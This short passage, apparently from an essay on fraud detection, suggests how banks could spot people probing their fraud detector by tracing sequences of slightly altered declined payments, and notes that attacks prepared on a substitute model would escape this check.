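Banks could test this better with their own records. Someone trying out stolen cards tends to change the card and leave much else the same, while someone probing a detector for weaknesses would be more likely to repeat a similar fraud, changing one or two fields at a time and keeping the changes that worked. A bank could look for such sequences among its declined payments and check whether similar payments later passed. This would miss anyone who prepared the whole attack on a substitute model, because the bank would see only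 the finished payment.
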